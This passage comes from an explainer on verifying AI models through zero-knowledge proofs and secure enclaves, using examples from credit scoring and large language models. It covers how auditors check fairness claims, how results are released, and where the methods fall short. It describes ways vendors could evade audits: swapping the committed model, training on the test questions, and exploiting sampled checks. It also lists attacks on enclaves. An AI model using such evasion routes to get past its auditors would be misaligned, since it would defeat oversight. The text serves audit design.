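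- a = 40 × 3 = 120
- b = 5 × 4 = 20
- c = 60 × 1 = 60
- s = 400 + a + b − c = 480
- 529 − s = 49, which is in the list of whole numbers from 0 to 1,023

The last line proves that the applicant scored below 530. It uses a list because the arithmetic in these proofs wraps around at a large prime number (here about 2.13 billion), as a clock does at twelve, so "less than" has no direct meaning. If the applicant had scored 540, 529 − s would be −11, which wraps around to a number just under 2.13 billion that is not in the list.

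With five equations for each applicant, the audit has 1,000. The vendor commits to all the values in them, and the auditor has to confirm that every equation holds without seeing those values. Let e₁ be the difference between the two sides of the first equation, e₂ the difference in the second, and so on. The proof combines them into one polynomial:

P(x) = e₁x + e₂x² + … + e₁₀₀₀x¹⁰⁰⁰

If every equation holds, P(x) is zero for every x, but if any fails, P(x) is zero for at most 1,000 values of x. The auditor picks x at random from about 10³⁷ possibilities, so a false calculation has almost no chance of passing. The vendor has to commit to its values before it learns x, since otherwise it could choose errors that cancel out. Real systems use more elaborate polynomials and add random numbers to hide the values. They usually compute x from a hash of the commitments, so the vendor can produce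 the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

The auditor gets a statement such as "the committed model approves 50 of these 100 men and 40 of these 100 women", and a proof that it is true. The proof hides everything except the answer, but a few exact scores can be enough to work out a formula like this one, so the vendor still has to be careful about which questions it accepts.

### Proofs about training and fairness

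Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built ZkAudit, a system that also covers training. The vendor commits to its training data, proves that training on those data produced the committed weights, and then answers questions about the data or the weights. They tested it on image classifiers from the MobileNet family, which are small enough for a phone, and on a film recommender trained on 900,188 ratings. Proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on how precisely the system represented decimals. Checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. The proofs require whole-number arithmetic, which reduced the classifiers' accuracy by less than one percentage point.

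One of their audits addressed a suspicion that a platform was secretly pushing an item down its rankings. The vendor runs the committed model on a random sample of items and proves where the disputed item ranks among them. The sample sizes match a standard formula for estimating a share to within a margin m with 90% confidence:

n = ln(2 / 0.10) / (2m²)

A margin of error of five percentage points required 600 items and cost $0.42 to prove, while a margin of one point required 14,979 items and cost $10.59. An audit that checked 1,020 training images for similarity to a copyright holder's work cost $108. The most expensive audit, which trained the recommender twice to see what a change would do, cost $8,456. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues compare this with the $13 million that an average S&P 500 company pays for a financial audit, but the comparison is generous because the recommender has only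 6,040 users.

*FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves fairness without running the model on any applicants. For a weighted sum like the lender's, the gap between two groups' average scores depends only on the weights and the groups' average characteristics. If men earn €400 more a month than women and the groups are otherwise alike on average, men will score 40 × 0.4 = 16 points higher on average. A neural network has many layers, each of which can increase or reduce such a difference. FairZK calculates the most that each layer could increase it and uses this to derive a limit on the final gap. It takes the groups' averages, and how far individuals can differ from them, from public statistics such as a census.

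FairZK produced a proof for a network with 47 million weights in 343 seconds. Zhang and colleagues report that an earlier system, described in *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), took several minutes for a network with 130 weights. The two are not directly comparable, because FairProof deals with whether a model treats similar individuals alike. FairZK gains speed by proving only a limit on the gap, so a fair model could get a poor result. Loan applicants may also differ from the population in the census.

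### Language models

Proving single replies from models with tens of billions of weights is no longer computationally prohibitive, though *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still described proofs for models of that size that way in April 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. In the same month, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved complete replies from a 32-billion-weight model on a single graphics processor (GPU).

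Other researchers prove only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) did this for some layers of a 70-billion-weight model, and *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) did it for parts of the calculation in a much smaller one.

| | Model | What the proof covers | Time or cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | By default, the one token that follows a passage of 1,024 | 71 to 93 times the GPU time that a fast server needs to read the passage | Yes |
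| Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | Every token of the reply | 92.5 seconds and 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens | No |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | Llama 2, 70 billion weights | A sample of layers | One run | Not in the prototype, according to Song |
| Song | Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | A sample of the calculation | 450 seconds of GPU time | Yes, by design |

FlashProve's model is the largest of these by far. Some larger reported figures need careful reading. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), for example, describes a system built on the very large DeepSeek-V3 but reports timings for only some components.

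At Solberg's prices, an audit with 1,000 long requests would cost only about $64 and keep one GPU busy for 26 hours. But each Sable proof leaks a little information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal a secret model completely. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, and an auditor could easily afford it for a few thousand test questions. A vendor proving every answer to every customer would need dozens of times its present computing power.

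FlashProve and Sable both produce proofs about a whole-number version of the model. Commercial models use decimals and round them slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process at once, so the same question can produce different answers. Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version differed from its original in 7% to 9% of cases. A proof about the whole-number version therefore doesn't fully apply to the original, so a vendor that wants the proof to cover its product has to sell the whole-number version.

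Song avoids this by letting the vendor run its usual software and checking that sampled parts of the calculation are within rounding error. But sampling weakens the guarantee. At the default settings, a vendor could get just under half of the calculation wrong on every reply and still pass, though one that answered with a cheaper model throughout would be caught. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth would make proofs about 6.6 times as expensive.

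Some sampling methods also reveal part of the model. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), checking a reply takes about 12 milliseconds, but each proof includes the weights from the sampled part of the model. A vendor that wants to keep its weights secret could therefore allow only a limited number of these checks.

Proofs of training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) handles language models with up to 13 billion weights. For 512 tokens, it took 131 seconds to prove the parts of the calculation that it covers, and committing to a model of that size takes about half an hour. Companies train large models on trillions of tokens, so nobody will prove a whole training run this way soon.

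### Secure enclaves

These proofs hide the model from the auditor, but the vendor has to see the test questions to run them. It could then train its next model on the questions, making them useless as a test. A secure enclave can protect both the model and the questions. It is a part of a processor whose memory even the computer's owner cannot read.

The vendor and the auditor first agree on a program to run the tests and on which results it may release. The processor loads the program and signs a fingerprint of it with a key that the manufacturer built in, a step called remote attestation. Both sides compare the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. If it matches, the vendor sends its model and the auditor sends the questions, encrypted so that only the enclave can open them. The program runs the model on the questions and releases the agreed results, such as the share of dangerous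 requests that the model refused.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried this with AI companies and governments. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes its small pilot with staff from the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own, the institute hosted a set of biology questions, and an enclave on an NVIDIA H100 processor brought them together. Because the pilot put none of Anthropic's secrets at risk, it could not show whether a company would trust an enclave with a valuable model.

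A later pilot did use a proprietary model, from Google. The test prompts were also secret, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. They came from the benchmark organisation MLCommons and from Singapore's AI safety institute, which had held them in reserve. This pilot is better evidence that the method is practical, because both sides had secrets to protect. NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and the owners of sensitive data, and expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

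An enclave does not have to prove any equations, so it avoids most of the extra computing. But both sides have to trust the company that made the processor. Song lists three things that could fail: the manufacturer's keys, its firmware, and the processor's resistance to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. Someone who stole a signing key could fake an attestation. Both sides also have to read the agreed program carefully, because the enclave will release whatever the program outputs, even if that includes the secrets.

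Proofs require less trust of this kind, but they depend on correct software. Solberg reports that researchers have used a proof checker to verify FlashProve's mathematical protocol but have only tested the programs that carry it out. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full proofs for occasional audits where nobody wants to rely on hardware, sampled checks for large volumes of requests, and enclaves where both sides accept the processor. That seems about right, although an auditor with secret questions has good reason to prefer an enclave even for a single audit.

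### What a valid result leaves open

A proof about 200 applications covers only those 200. If the auditor drew them all from one city, the gap in the countryside could be much larger, and the proof would still be valid. The problem is worse when the vendor chooses the data. ZkAudit can prove that a model was trained on a particular dataset, but not that the data is genuine, and Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no protection against someone who has tampered with the records. The proof can also start from a public model that someone else trained, in which case a copyright audit covers only the images the vendor added.

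The vendor might also commit to a fair model, prove that it is fair, and use another one for customers. To rule this out, somebody has to check that customers' answers come from the committed model too. For a small credit model, the vendor could attach a proof to every decision. For a large model, the lender could record all the answers and then ask for proofs of a random few. If the substitute had changed 5% of the decisions, 100 random checks would catch at least one of them with a probability of

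1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

This is far more reliable than the statistical detection of falsified answers that Goyal and colleagues tested.

No proof can establish that the auditor chose the right measure. Northpointe could have proved that COMPAS was about equally calibrated for black and white defendants, and ProPublica's objection would have been just as strong. A lender could prove that it approves men and women equally often, even if it turns down far more women than men who would have repaid. If the auditor measures accuracy against biased records, the proof will establish only that the model agrees with those records.

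A proof also doesn't explain why a model behaves as it does. The refused applicant would learn that the committed formula did give 480 points, but not what to dispute. The vendor could do better by proving a counterfactual, such as that the same formula would have accepted the applicant with an income of €4,250. The applicant would then know that this part of the explanation was true of the model, an assurance most post-hoc explanations don't offer. If a language model gave dangerous advice, a proof would confirm that the model produced it but wouldn't show why.

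Supporters of these methods can reply that ordinary audits have the same gaps. An auditor who has all the weights still has to choose test data and a measure, may be examining a different model from the one in use, and usually cannot explain a large network's behaviour. Goyal and colleagues cite several studies in which companies could manipulate the evidence that auditors rely on, and proofs and enclaves make such manipulation harder. The reply is fair, and when everyone agrees on what to measure, such as an approval gap, a proof may be better evidence than an auditor's word.

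But auditors don't always know at the start which questions to ask. A proof that the first sepsis model had a low AUROC at the University of Michigan would not have prompted anyone to ask whether the model relied on doctors' antibiotic orders.
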